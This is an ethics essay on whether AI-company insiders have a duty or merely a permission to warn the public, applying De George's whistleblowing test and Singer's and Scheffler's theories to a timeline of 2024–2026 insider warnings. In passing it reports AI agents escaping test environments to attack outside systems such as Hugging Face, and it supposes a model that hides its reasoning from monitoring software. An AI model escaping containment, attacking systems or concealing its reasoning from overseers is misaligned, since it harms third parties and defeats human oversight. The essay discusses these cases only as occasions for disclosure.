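# Whether AI insiders have a duty to warn or only a permission

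## What AI insiders have disclosed, and how a duty differs from a permission

People who work at companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes learn of serious dangers before anyone outside does. An AI insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer who has non-public knowledge of its systems or conduct. Disclosure, or whistleblowing, means telling people outside the company (a regulator, legislators, the press or the public) about a danger. Much of the writing on whistleblowing is about when disclosure is acceptable. A further question is whether an insider who would do nothing wrong by speaking has a duty to speak, or whether speaking is admirable but optional because it requires so much sacrifice.

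Suppose a researcher at an AI company has seen test results suggesting that an unreleased model hides its reasoning from the software that monitors it. She has told her manager and then the safety team, but training has continued. About thirty colleagues have seen the same results, and most of her savings are in company shares. Is she doing wrong if she says nothing and keeps working? Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, put a similar question to his peers when he resigned in September 2026. He asked whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Urging people to speak is different from telling them that silence would be wrong.

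### Insider warnings, 2024 to 2026

Coxon had predecessors, and several people have followed him.

- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk.
- August and September 2024: Two of the signers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, told Californian lawmakers that OpenAI had deployed its GPT-4 model in India in breach of internal safety procedures, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian survey of such warnings. Saunders then told a United States Senate hearing that the company had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of thorough testing.
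- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". That same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a *New York Times* essay on its advertising strategy, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recorded.
- July 2026: More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called, in Nolan's summary, for tools to slow automated AI development.
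- September 2026: Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by the account of Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He later told the New York City Council that the companies were "extremely reckless", as AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reported.
- October 2026: OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on a date that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives as 1 October. The three say that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, and the company says that they mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported.
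- October 2026: David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and warned in *The Atlantic* that the leading firms were doing too little about the risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).
- November 2026: More than two dozen sources described fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Two days later Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explained that he had left Anthropic partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for its existence.
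- December 2026: By the start of the month Vie McCoy had resigned from OpenAI, warning that people might permanently lose their say over their own future, according to a Hindi-language report, Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*.

The question became pressing in 2026 because AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into the systems of outside companies. In the largest case, Portfolio reports, the research organisation METR found that about 700 running copies of OpenAI's models had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, so the episode is better evidence that staff may know of dangers inside a company well before anybody else does than of how OpenAI's public products behave.

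But few of the 2026 warnings contained new facts. The claim about GPT-4 in India was a specific allegation that an outsider could in principle check, while most of what insiders said later was judgment. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The details of the summer's break-ins came largely from the companies and METR. Portfolio observed that the November report on unreleased models offered no comparable measurements of how well people can still control the systems, and that much of it relied on anonymous accounts. An estimate from someone who works with the systems still carries information that a critic's estimate lacks, but a duty to warn is easier to establish when the insider knows a fact that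 others don't.

Most of the people whose conduct is in doubt are not on the list. According to Portfolio, Kokotajlo has said that several former colleagues have privately told him their worries since the Hugging Face attack. A reader can admire Coxon without a theory of duty, but needs one to say whether an insider who confides only in a friend does anything wrong.

### Four kinds of act

Two yes-or-no questions sort most acts. Is it wrong to do the act, and is it wrong to leave it undone?

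| Kind of act | Is doing it wrong? | Is leaving it undone wrong? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | No | Reading a neighbour's letters |
| Obligatory (a duty) | No | Yes | Repaying a loan when you have the money |
| Permitted | No | No | Taking the bus instead of the train |
| Supererogatory | No | No, though doing it earns praise | Giving a kidney to a stranger |

Supererogatory acts are permitted acts that are good, praiseworthy, and more than duty requires. The table uses "permitted" more narrowly, only for acts that a person may equally well do or not do. Philosophers often use the word for any act that is not wrong, which includes every duty. Here, "allowed" has that wider sense. A researcher who stays silent can be blamed if disclosure belongs in the second row of the table, but not if it belongs in the last.

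The philosopher J. O. Urmson argued for the fourth category in his essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958). He complained that moral theorists usually sorted acts into duties, wrongs, and morally indifferent acts, which left no room for the best things people do. His best-known example is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The act is clearly not indifferent, but if the soldier had stayed where he was, nobody could have accused him of failing in his duty, and no officer could decently have told him that he ought to have jumped.

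Urmson's example of two doctors applies more directly to insiders. One doctor, in the same position as countless others elsewhere, volunteers to join the depleted medical staff of a city with plague. Another already has patients in such a city and, though terrified, stays with them. Both are heroic, but only the volunteer goes beyond duty, because the doctor who stays is doing what he owes his patients, even though most people would run. An act can therefore require courage and sacrifice and still be a duty. Much depends on what the person already owed, and an insider's position may resemble either doctor's.

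Urmson also noticed that the volunteer may well say he is only doing his duty, although nobody else could have demanded the act of him. This is a reason for caution with whistleblowers' testimony. Zarkesh wrote that recent events had made him feel "compelled to speak up", and there is no reason to doubt it. But a person can feel compelled to do something that goes beyond duty, so the feeling does not show whether colleagues who lack it are breaching a duty.

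Urmson's reasons for separating duty from heroism were partly practical. If ordinary people can't meet a code of duties, they will break it so often that they stop taking any of it seriously. Duties are also things that people may demand of one another, so a lender may demand repayment of a loan, but nobody may demand another person's kidney.

People may draw the line between duty and permission where it suits them. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic. He was writing about whether his work did good rather than whether to speak out, but an employee with a great deal to lose by speaking out is similarly tempted to decide that doing so is optional.

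### Duty, defeat and excuse

People often confuse three questions when they argue about a silent insider: whether she had a duty to speak, whether what she stood to lose released her from that duty, and whether she deserves blame for her silence.

Most duties are pro tanto, meaning that they hold unless a weightier consideration defeats them. W. D. Ross gave the classic account of such duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he called them prima facie duties. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find an injured cyclist. Your promise gave you a real duty, but the cyclist's need defeats it, so you do nothing wrong by missing lunch, though you should still explain yourself to your friend. Suppose instead that you missed lunch because a new medicine had muddled your memory. Nothing defeated your duty, so you failed in it, but you have an excuse, which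 is a fact that removes or reduces blame without changing the duty.

The case of the researcher with the worrying test results could differ in three ways. In the first version, the results came from a fault in the monitoring software, which the company had already found and published. She had nothing to disclose, so the duty never arose. In the second, the results were sound, but she was in the country on a work visa and her child's treatment depended on the company's insurance. If the risk of such a large sacrifice defeats the duty, her silence was not wrong, and speaking would have been good but not required. In the third, she could have coped with the consequences of speaking, but a company lawyer told her, falsely, that talking even to a regulator would be a crime, and she believed him. She still had a duty to speak and failed to fulfil it, but she had a good excuse.

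The three silences look alike from outside, but they differ in what she owes afterwards. If cost defeated the duty, the duty returns once the cost falls, for instance when she finds a new job with new insurance, and she has no earlier failure to make good. If she had only an excuse, she must speak as soon as she learns the truth, and she also owes some explanation for the delay. The distinction matters for the company too. If fear of reprisal defeats the duty, a company that frightens its staff enough has freed them from what they owed the public, which is an uncomfortable result. Anyone who rejects it can say that threats give employees an excuse but leave the duty in place.

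In *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022), the philosopher Eric Boot observes that employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and that some whistleblowers go to prison. He asks whether disclosure is therefore better seen as supererogatory, meaning good but not required. This treatment bears on the second question, whether the harm a person would suffer can defeat a duty, but it cannot show that there was no duty to begin with. The argument is also weaker when the risk is smaller, since someone who can warn a regulator anonymously and at little risk cannot rely on what happened to people who did so openly.

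### Moral duty, legal duty and the right to warn

A moral duty is also distinct from a legal one. Some laws do require people to report, such as the American state laws that oblige teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. The main US federal proposal for AI insiders is the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Those provisions would protect people who choose to report, but would not require anyone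 to do so. Even if the bill became law, an insider could stay silent without breaking them, though staying silent might still be morally wrong.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also claims a permission for employees rather than a duty. Its four principles are all commitments for companies to make, and its strongest claim on behalf of employees is that, where no adequate anonymous channel exists, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld showed in 1913 why this is not yet a duty to report. When one person has a claim against another, the matching duty falls on the other. An employee's right to warn therefore obliges her employer not to stop or punish her, but it does not oblige her to warn. Similarly, people's right to vote does not settle whether they ought to vote. A right to speak usually protects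 the choice to stay silent as well.

Such a right could still indirectly affect whether insiders have a duty to speak. If an insider is excused from that duty mainly because of what she would lose by speaking, then a company that honours the right, or a law that enforces it, takes away part of her excuse. Employees who win protection for speaking may therefore be more to blame if they stay silent, though the letter does not draw this conclusion.

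Calls for more whistleblowing also do not imply a duty. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies need more people to hold them to account, including staff who object loudly and sometimes quit and speak in public (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). He may well be right, but it can be true that more members of a group should do something even if no particular member does wrong by declining, just as a town may need more volunteer firefighters although no one resident has to become one.

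All of this presupposes that disclosure is permitted, which is contested. Boot notes that people often treat whistleblowing as at least pro tanto wrong, and so in need of justification, usually because it breaches confidence or loyalty. Real cases are also rarely clear-cut. OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, while the researchers deny ever sharing confidential material outside the company, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. Nobody can have a duty, all things considered, to do what is wrong, so an insider who doubts whether she may speak has to settle that doubt first. Suppose her evidence is good, she has tried the routes inside the company, and whatever she owed her employer in confidence or loyalty no longer stands in the way. She may then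 speak, but it is still an open question whether she has a duty to.

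## De George's test for when whistleblowing is allowed and when it is required

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, proposed the best-known test for when whistleblowing is allowed and when it is required. He set it out in a 1981 essay on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Some of Ford's engineers knew about the weakness, and De George asked whether they should have told the public. His test has five conditions. An employee who meets three of them may go public, but only one who meets all five has a duty to.

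### The five conditions

De George called his test "a rule of thumb", in the wording that Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. Employees of large companies may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

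For a duty, De George added two more conditions:

4. the employee has "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is "strong evidence" that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

Other versions soften the last condition. Course material from TU Delft requires good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) requires a reasonable belief that going public will bring the necessary change and is worth the risk to the whistleblower. Both versions account for what the employee may lose, which the 1981 wording leaves out. In *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2007), Mathieu Bouville complained that De George draws the line between optional and mandatory whistleblowing without regard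 to the employee. His complaint is fair to the early wording but much less so to the softer versions.

Summaries of the test also tend to treat conditions for a duty to blow the whistle as conditions for permission. Ethics Sage lists all five as conditions for permission, and Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, lists documented evidence as one. Under De George's version, an employee who is sure of a danger but can't prove it may speak or stay silent, but under these summaries she would have no permission to speak.

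De George set stricter conditions for a duty to blow the whistle than for permission to do so. Whistleblowing breaks a promise of confidentiality and can cause blameless colleagues to lose their jobs, but a serious danger and a company that has had its chance to deal with it are enough to justify it. A duty requires more because the person who speaks is likely to suffer for it. According to Ethics Sage, the test rests on the principle that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so without much harm to themselves. If nobody will believe the warning or act on it, the employee loses her career and the public is no safer. De George also thought it unreasonable to expect engineers to be ready to give up their jobs whenever they disagreed with management about safety.

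An AI insider who has good evidence and has already tried the company's internal channels therefore meets the first three conditions and most of the fourth. Whether it is wrong for her to stay silent depends almost entirely on the fifth.

### Davis's three paradoxes

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that De George's account, which he called the standard theory, does not fit what people know about real whistleblowers. He would have accepted a few exceptions, but he thought there were too many for the theory to hold.

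His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (about 12°C), and managers at two NASA centres challenged the analysis, according to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven astronauts. Boisjoly later testified before the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, and Davis treats that testimony as the whistleblowing.

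The paradox of burden starts from the principle that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. Whistleblowing rarely meets that condition, so the standard theory implies that hardly any whistleblower had a duty to speak, although many are convinced that they did. According to a teaching case from Texas A&M University (2017), Boisjoly had a family to support and, at his age, little prospect of finding another job if Thiokol fired him. Bouville cites interviews in which Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) found that two thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire, and that 84 percent suffered severe depression or anxiety.

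The paradox of missing harm concerns De George's requirement that going public could avert a serious harm. By the time Boisjoly testified, the astronauts were dead. On Davis's reading, he could still prevent a false official record of why they had died. A false record is a kind of harm, but if "harm" is defined broadly enough to include it, the word means little more than "moral wrong". If it is defined more narrowly, the standard theory does not cover one of the most admired cases of whistleblowing.

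The paradox of failure arises because the duty to blow the whistle depends on good reason to think that disclosure will work, but whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about and can usually see this in advance. The theory therefore implies that few of them had a duty, and it does not easily explain why those who went ahead were right to do so.

Davis also doubted that the theory could explain how whistleblowing can be allowed without being required. The fifth condition is again the source of the difficulty. If disclosure needs a justification because it breaks promises and hurts colleagues, it is hard to see what justifies a disclosure that will probably achieve nothing. An insider who failed the fifth condition would then lack even a permission, and one who met it would have a duty, so whistleblowing would never be optional. But an insider can have some chance of success without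 having "strong evidence" of it. A one in ten chance of preventing many deaths may justify breaking a promise without obliging someone to give up her career.

### Which objections survive

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, replied that all three paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of the model cases, including Challenger and the Pinto. He is most convincing about missing harm. The Challenger astronauts were beyond help, but NASA intended to fly the shuttle again. If the commission had misunderstood the cause, later crews would have been in danger, so honest testimony could prevent serious harm in the ordinary sense. Some wrongdoing endangers nobody, such as a contractor quietly overcharging the government, but De George's rule of thumb was about product safety, so these cases don't contradict it. Most AI warnings are about danger, so the paradox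 hardly applies to them.

The paradox of burden partly remains. Some of it comes from the way people use the word "whistleblower". Bouville quotes the political scientist C. Fred Alford, who holds that a whistleblower is "defined by the retaliation he or she receives", and that someone who suffers none is just a responsible employee doing her job. By that definition, all whistleblowers have suffered. Employees who quietly warned a regulator and kept their jobs seldom appear in ethics textbooks. De George can also accept that most famous whistleblowers did more than duty required, even if they were sure they had to speak.

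However, Boisjoly's case suggests that some duties hold even when they require great personal sacrifice. A witness must not mislead a presidential commission, even if he may lose his job for being honest. That duty does not come from the principle that people must prevent harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, so even if the standard theory is right about preventing harm, it can't fully explain when people must speak. Davis instead traced the whistleblower's obligation to "complicity in wrongdoing", in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. Kline objected that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even when disclosure may badly damage a company's reputation, jobs and share price. The aim of preventing harm easily explains that support.

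The paradox of failure is the most serious of the three, and it applies even to disclosures that succeed. Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, found that its financial planners were knowingly giving harmful advice to elderly and vulnerable customers. Novakovic recounts that Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the Australian financial regulator to act before he went to the press in 2013. The bank's rogue planners lost their jobs, and a royal commission into financial services followed. Morris was fired too, his family left him under the financial strain, and doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. His disclosure worked about as well as any could, but when he approached the journalists, he could hardly have had strong evidence that they would succeed where the regulator had not, so on De George's early wording he had no duty to speak.

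In *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), a commentary on De George's account, W. Michael Hoffman and Mark Schwartz discuss legal protection and audit committees, among other subjects. Both bear on De George's conditions. An audit committee is made up of directors who don't run the company day to day, so it gives an employee someone to tell who is not her manager's ally, and exhausting the internal channels becomes more than a formality. Legal protection reduces the burden of speaking out that Davis described. Ethics Sage points to two American laws that forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act. AI insiders whose worries concern safety rather than fraud have less to rely on while the federal bill written for them is pending. These reforms also leave the paradox of failure largely in place, because protecting whistleblowers does not make anyone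 act on their warnings.

### Can a duty be heroic?

Bouville objects that people who want more whistleblowing call it a moral obligation and also call whistleblowers heroes. He thinks they can't do both, because "a hero necessarily goes beyond the call of duty" and an insider who is obliged to speak only does their duty by speaking.

This definition of a hero is too narrow. Urmson's doctor who stays with his plague patients is doing his duty, and he is a hero because most people in his place would have run. This kind of admiration depends on how hard an act is, and a hard act can still be a duty. Bouville's argument shows only that one act by one person can't be both required and supererogatory. It is consistent to say that insiders have a duty to speak and that fulfilling it takes heroism.

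Bouville's own target is a textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, *Ethics in Engineering*, which treats whistleblowing as an obligation that "may become supererogatory" if the consequences for the employee are too harsh. He compares the idea of "mandatory but supererogatory" unfavourably with "separate but equal". But the textbook's word is "become", which doesn't imply that whistleblowing is both at once. Once the harm to the employee defeats the pro tanto duty, whistleblowing is a good act that nobody has to do.

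Bouville is more convincing about honesty. He observes that an employee who doesn't want to lose his career will not say so, and will claim a duty to his family instead. Since the employee decides which duties to invoke and which takes priority, his choice looks like an obligation. Bouville would prefer him to call it a choice. A family's needs can be a real reason for silence, but an employee who relies on them should ask whether he would accept the same reason from a stranger.

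He also challenges anyone who condemns a silent employee. They could sell their house and everything else they own and send the money to people who are starving. He says this would save more lives than any whistleblower has, yet practically nobody does it. He concludes that when we claim people must save lives at great personal sacrifice, we make a rule for others that we don't follow ourselves. The charge of hypocrisy is a good one, but a rule can be correct even if the people who state it break it. The comparison is more useful as a check on consistency. Anyone who thinks an insider must give up her career for a modest chance of saving lives should be able to explain why the insider doesn't owe as much to charity. The likely answers are that she knows something others don't, or that her job is to protect the public, and De George's conditions include neither.

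### A safety tester and the five conditions

Suppose an AI company employs a tester to find out whether its new model will help people sabotage the control systems of water plants. In 12 of 40 trials, with the usual safeguards switched on, the model produces instructions that a plant engineer judges workable. Under company policy, failing results go to the committee that approves releases. The committee receives a report that covers every test except hers, and agrees to release the model in three weeks.

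De George's first condition concerns harm that the product "will" do. This suited a car, since with enough Pintos on the road some were bound to be hit from behind. The tester can say only that the model makes it more likely that someone will poison a water supply. If the condition required certainty, it would rule out nearly every warning about AI, so it is more sensible to count a serious enough risk. Twelve workable answers out of forty would probably meet that standard, since one successful poisoning could make thousands of people ill.

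She tells her manager, who says the results were too noisy to include. The head of safety promises to look into it. She then writes to the board's safety committee and hears nothing for ten days. De George's third condition requires her to exhaust the internal channels, but the model will be released before she can do that. The TU Delft version handles this better because it requires only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. With at most eleven days left before the release, she has done enough to meet that condition.

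The evidence condition is partly met. The tester can use the policy, the test log and the report to prove that the committee never saw her results. It is harder to prove that the model is dangerous. The company can say that 28 of the 40 trials produced nothing useful, that a saboteur would still need access to a plant, and that a similar answer is available elsewhere. An impartial observer would need expert help to decide. She may also be unable to copy the files without breaking a promise or a law. But Novakovic's version of the condition requires only that the whistleblower "have, or have accessible" the documents, so it may be enough for her to tell a regulator exactly which file to ask for.

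The remaining condition is likely success. For a public warning to prevent the harm, a journalist or official has to take it up, experts have to find it credible, someone with the power to delay the release has to do so, and the company has to fix the fault during the delay. Suppose each step has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all four happen is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. The chance of preventing the harm is lower still if a rival sells a model with the same weakness. Every version of the fifth condition requires more than this, whether it calls for "strong evidence" or a reasonable belief that change will follow. The tester therefore meets the first four conditions, on a generous reading, but not the fifth, so De George's test permits her to warn the public but does not require her to.

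A lone insider will nearly always end up here, because she controls only whether the first step starts. Coxon's resignation posts reached a huge audience, but that alone does not delay a release. An AI insider is also in a worse position than the Ford engineers in one respect. A car maker can recall a defective car, but a company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them, because anyone can copy and run them. A warning that comes after the release may therefore be too late.

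### What follows without the likely-success condition

Dropping the condition altogether would go too far, because the tester would then have a duty to give up her career even if she knew that nobody would listen, and so would every colleague who held the same documents. Bouville says that a warning that achieves nothing was the wrong decision, whatever the motive. That is too strict, because it judges the decision by its outcome. An employee who warned of a danger on good evidence made a reasonable decision, even if her company ignored her or the product later proved safe. De George's condition is better on this point because it depends on what she had reason to expect when she decided.

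But the strict version has its own bad consequence. If she has no duty unless she will probably succeed, then staff at a company known for ignoring criticism have no duty to criticise it. The duty would also disappear in countries where no regulator can stop a release, which is where the public most needs someone to speak up.

A better condition would weigh the chance of success against the size of the harm and what the tester would lose by speaking. Suppose that releasing the model carries a 1 in 50 chance of an attack that makes 5,000 people ill, so the expected number of illnesses is 100. A warning with a 13 percent chance of preventing the attack would avert 13 of them on average. These figures are invented, and a real tester's estimates would be very uncertain, but even a small chance of preventing a great harm clearly matters. If speaking would mean an awkward month for her, it is hard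 to see why she may stay silent. If she would lose her home and her profession, whether she may stay silent is much less clear, and depends on how much anyone can be required to sacrifice to prevent harm.

This weighing has to be done separately for each way of speaking out. De George asked about making information public, but the tester could instead write confidentially to a regulator that can demand the missing file. Once the regulator has the file, it doesn't need to take her word for the contents, so her chance of success may be higher, and the risk to her job is smaller if the regulator keeps her name confidential. She could then have a duty to write to the regulator but only a permission to call a newspaper.

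## The duty to prevent serious harm, and the limit set by personal cost

How much the tester must be prepared to lose depends on why she would have to speak at all. De George's test rests on a duty to prevent serious harm to others, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about how far that duty goes. They mostly had charity in mind, but the arguments also apply to insiders. For disclosure, the duty gives an argument from rescue:

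1. People must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so at a reasonable cost to themselves.
2. An insider can sometimes prevent serious harm by disclosing what she knows.
3. So when she can, and the cost to her is reasonable, she must disclose.

Few people would deny that insiders sometimes prevent harm, but a particular insider has a duty to warn only if her own warning has some chance of working. It is not obvious how large that chance must be or what makes a personal cost reasonable to bear, and most of the disagreement is about these two questions.

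### Singer's pond

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an example in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argues that if he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people from East Bengal refugees, and he wanted to show that people in rich countries who gave them nothing were doing wrong.

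Singer defended two principles. The strong one is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. This requires giving until giving more would hurt us as much as it would help a refugee. The weak one is that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. It requires less, though Singer thought it was enough to show that it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed while other people starve.

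The two principles often have different implications for insiders. Suppose a researcher can confidentially tell what she knows to a regulator with a good record of protecting its sources. She would lose an evening and perhaps some sleep, so even the weak principle obliges her to tell the regulator. Now suppose she can warn people only by going to the press, and would lose her profession and her family's health insurance as a result. Those losses are morally significant, so the weak principle does not oblige her to speak. The strong principle still does if the harm she would prevent is worse than her losses.

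The pond case supports only the weak principle, as Thomas Hurka points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* (2024). An argument for the stronger duty Singer preferred would have to start from a case in which a rescuer can save the child only by giving up something like both his legs, and people don't agree that he must. Comparing an insider with the passer-by at the pond therefore establishes a duty to warn only when she would sacrifice very little by disclosing.

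The passer-by at the pond can also see the child and is sure to succeed, while the people an insider might save are usually strangers who are not yet in danger. Hurka describes someone who finds a drowning child on the way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives. Many people think he should stop for the child, which suggests that the duty to rescue someone in an emergency is stronger than the general duty to do good. The tester's case resembles an emergency because she knows of a specific fault and the release is near. A researcher with a general fear about where the industry is heading has a weaker claim to be a rescuer, and most of the warnings of 2026 expressed that kind of fear.

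An insider's duty to warn is in one respect easier to accept than a duty to give to charity. A donor who saves one person from famine finds another in the same need, so modest demands can add up until they dominate the donor's life. An insider usually has only one warning to give, even if she feels the consequences for years. This partly answers Bouville's comparison with selling one's house to feed the starving.

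Singer also replied to Urmson, who feared that people would stop taking a moral code seriously if it required too much of them. Singer argued that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. If everyone at a company regards speaking to a regulator as an extraordinary act, few employees will do it, but their reluctance doesn't show that it is too much to ask.

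### Three limits on what an insider must lose

Three quantities help in comparing the harder cases. H is the size of the harm, p is how much disclosure would lower the chance of that harm, and c is what the insider would lose by speaking. H and c have to be on the same scale, such as years of serious hardship for one person. Then p × H is the expected harm averted, the amount she would prevent on average if she faced the same choice many times. Philosophers who agree that cost matters hold three main views on how c should compare with p × H.

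- On the comparable-importance view, which is Singer's strong principle, she must disclose if c < p × H.
- On the proportional view, she must disclose if k × c < p × H, where k is a number greater than 1.
- On the capped view, she must disclose if k × c < p × H and c is no greater than C, a fixed amount beyond which sacrifice is always optional.

Only losses to the insider and people close to her count toward c. Colleagues may lose their jobs if a release is cancelled, but those losses reduce the good she would do, so they are subtracted from p × H at their ordinary weight. She may not multiply them by k to justify staying silent.

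The proportional view comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Scheffler argued against the theory that everyone must always do whatever has the best results overall. Under that theory, people may devote time and energy to their own projects only as far as those projects matter impartially. Scheffler thought people should have more freedom than that to live by their own values, so he proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets each person give her own interests up to k times as much weight as other people's. If k is 10, she must accept a loss only when it would prevent a harm more than ten times as large.

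Under Scheffler's prerogative, the most that an insider must be willing to lose is p × H divided by k, which rises with the stakes and has no ceiling. In a footnote, Scheffler left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much other people stand to lose. As an example of such a limit, Hurka suggests that perhaps nobody ever has a duty to accept being tortured to death, even to save many lives.

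Scheffler also rejected a cruder limit on morality's demands, under which people would have to do as much good as possible for, say, half of their time and could do anything at all in the other half. He thought this would split a person into a perfect altruist and a perfect egoist. A safety researcher makes a similar mistake if she reasons that she may ignore a danger she discovers because her work already benefits the public. Her past sacrifices may count in her favour, but they do not make the new danger any smaller.

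It is hard to say what justifies k. Scheffler appealed to the personal point of view, from which people's own lives matter to them out of proportion to their impartial importance. Shelly Kagan doubted that this explains anything and thought it might only restate the idea that such permissions exist. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), he remarked that almost everyone uncritically accepts the complaint that consequentialism is too demanding. Kagan's challenge is fair, but without some multiplier the tester would have to give up ten years of her life to save strangers slightly more than ten years of theirs, and few people believe that.

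A single multiplier may also be too simple. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, replaced Scheffler's prerogative with one in which the weight of a loss is not proportional to its size. Hurka describes a version in which the multiplier k grows with the loss. Someone might be free to avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great, but free to keep her legs if it is less than twenty or thirty times as great. For an insider, k might be 5 for an awkward meeting with her manager and 25 for the end of her career.

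### When the chance is tiny and the harm enormous

The numbers in this example are invented. The unit is one bad year, meaning a year of serious hardship for one person. If the tester warns the press, she loses her job, her home and her profession, which amounts to 5 bad years. If she reports confidentially to a regulator, she has roughly a month of worry, which amounts to 0.1. Her multiplier k is 10 and the cap C is 3.

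Her warning about the water plants would avert 13 illnesses on average, and each counts as one bad year, so p × H is 13. We assume for simplicity that a warning to the regulator and one to the press are equally likely to prevent the attack. The last two rows of the table are for a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If each death counts as 40 bad years, H is 40 million. Her warning has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe in one row and is certain to prevent it in the other.

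| Disclosure | c | p × H | Comparable-importance view | Proportional view | Capped view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report about the water plants | 0.1 | 13 | Required | Required | Required |
| Press warning about the water plants | 5 | 13 | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Press warning with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe | 5 | 400 | Required | Required | Optional |
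| Press warning certain to prevent the catastrophe | 5 | 40 million | Required | Required | Optional |

On every view, the tester has a duty to make the confidential report. Whether she has to go to the press about the water plants depends on whether she may give her own losses extra weight.

The 1 in 100,000 chance is more troubling, because the comparable-importance and proportional views both oblige her to give up her career for such a long shot. The larger the harm, the smaller the chance needed to create a duty. If the danger were the death of all eight billion people, H would be 320 billion, and on the proportional view she would have to speak for any chance better than about 1 in 6.4 billion. Some insiders do think that AI could kill everyone, so under the argument from rescue this calculation applies to them.

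But no evidence that an insider is likely to have could distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, p × H would be 4 instead of 400, and none of the views would give her a duty to go to the press. Her warning might also do harm. If it turned out to be exaggerated, officials might ignore a better one the following year, or the company might let fewer researchers see its test results. Since p is the net change in the chance of the catastrophe, adding 1 in 100,000 to that chance through such effects would cancel the benefit.

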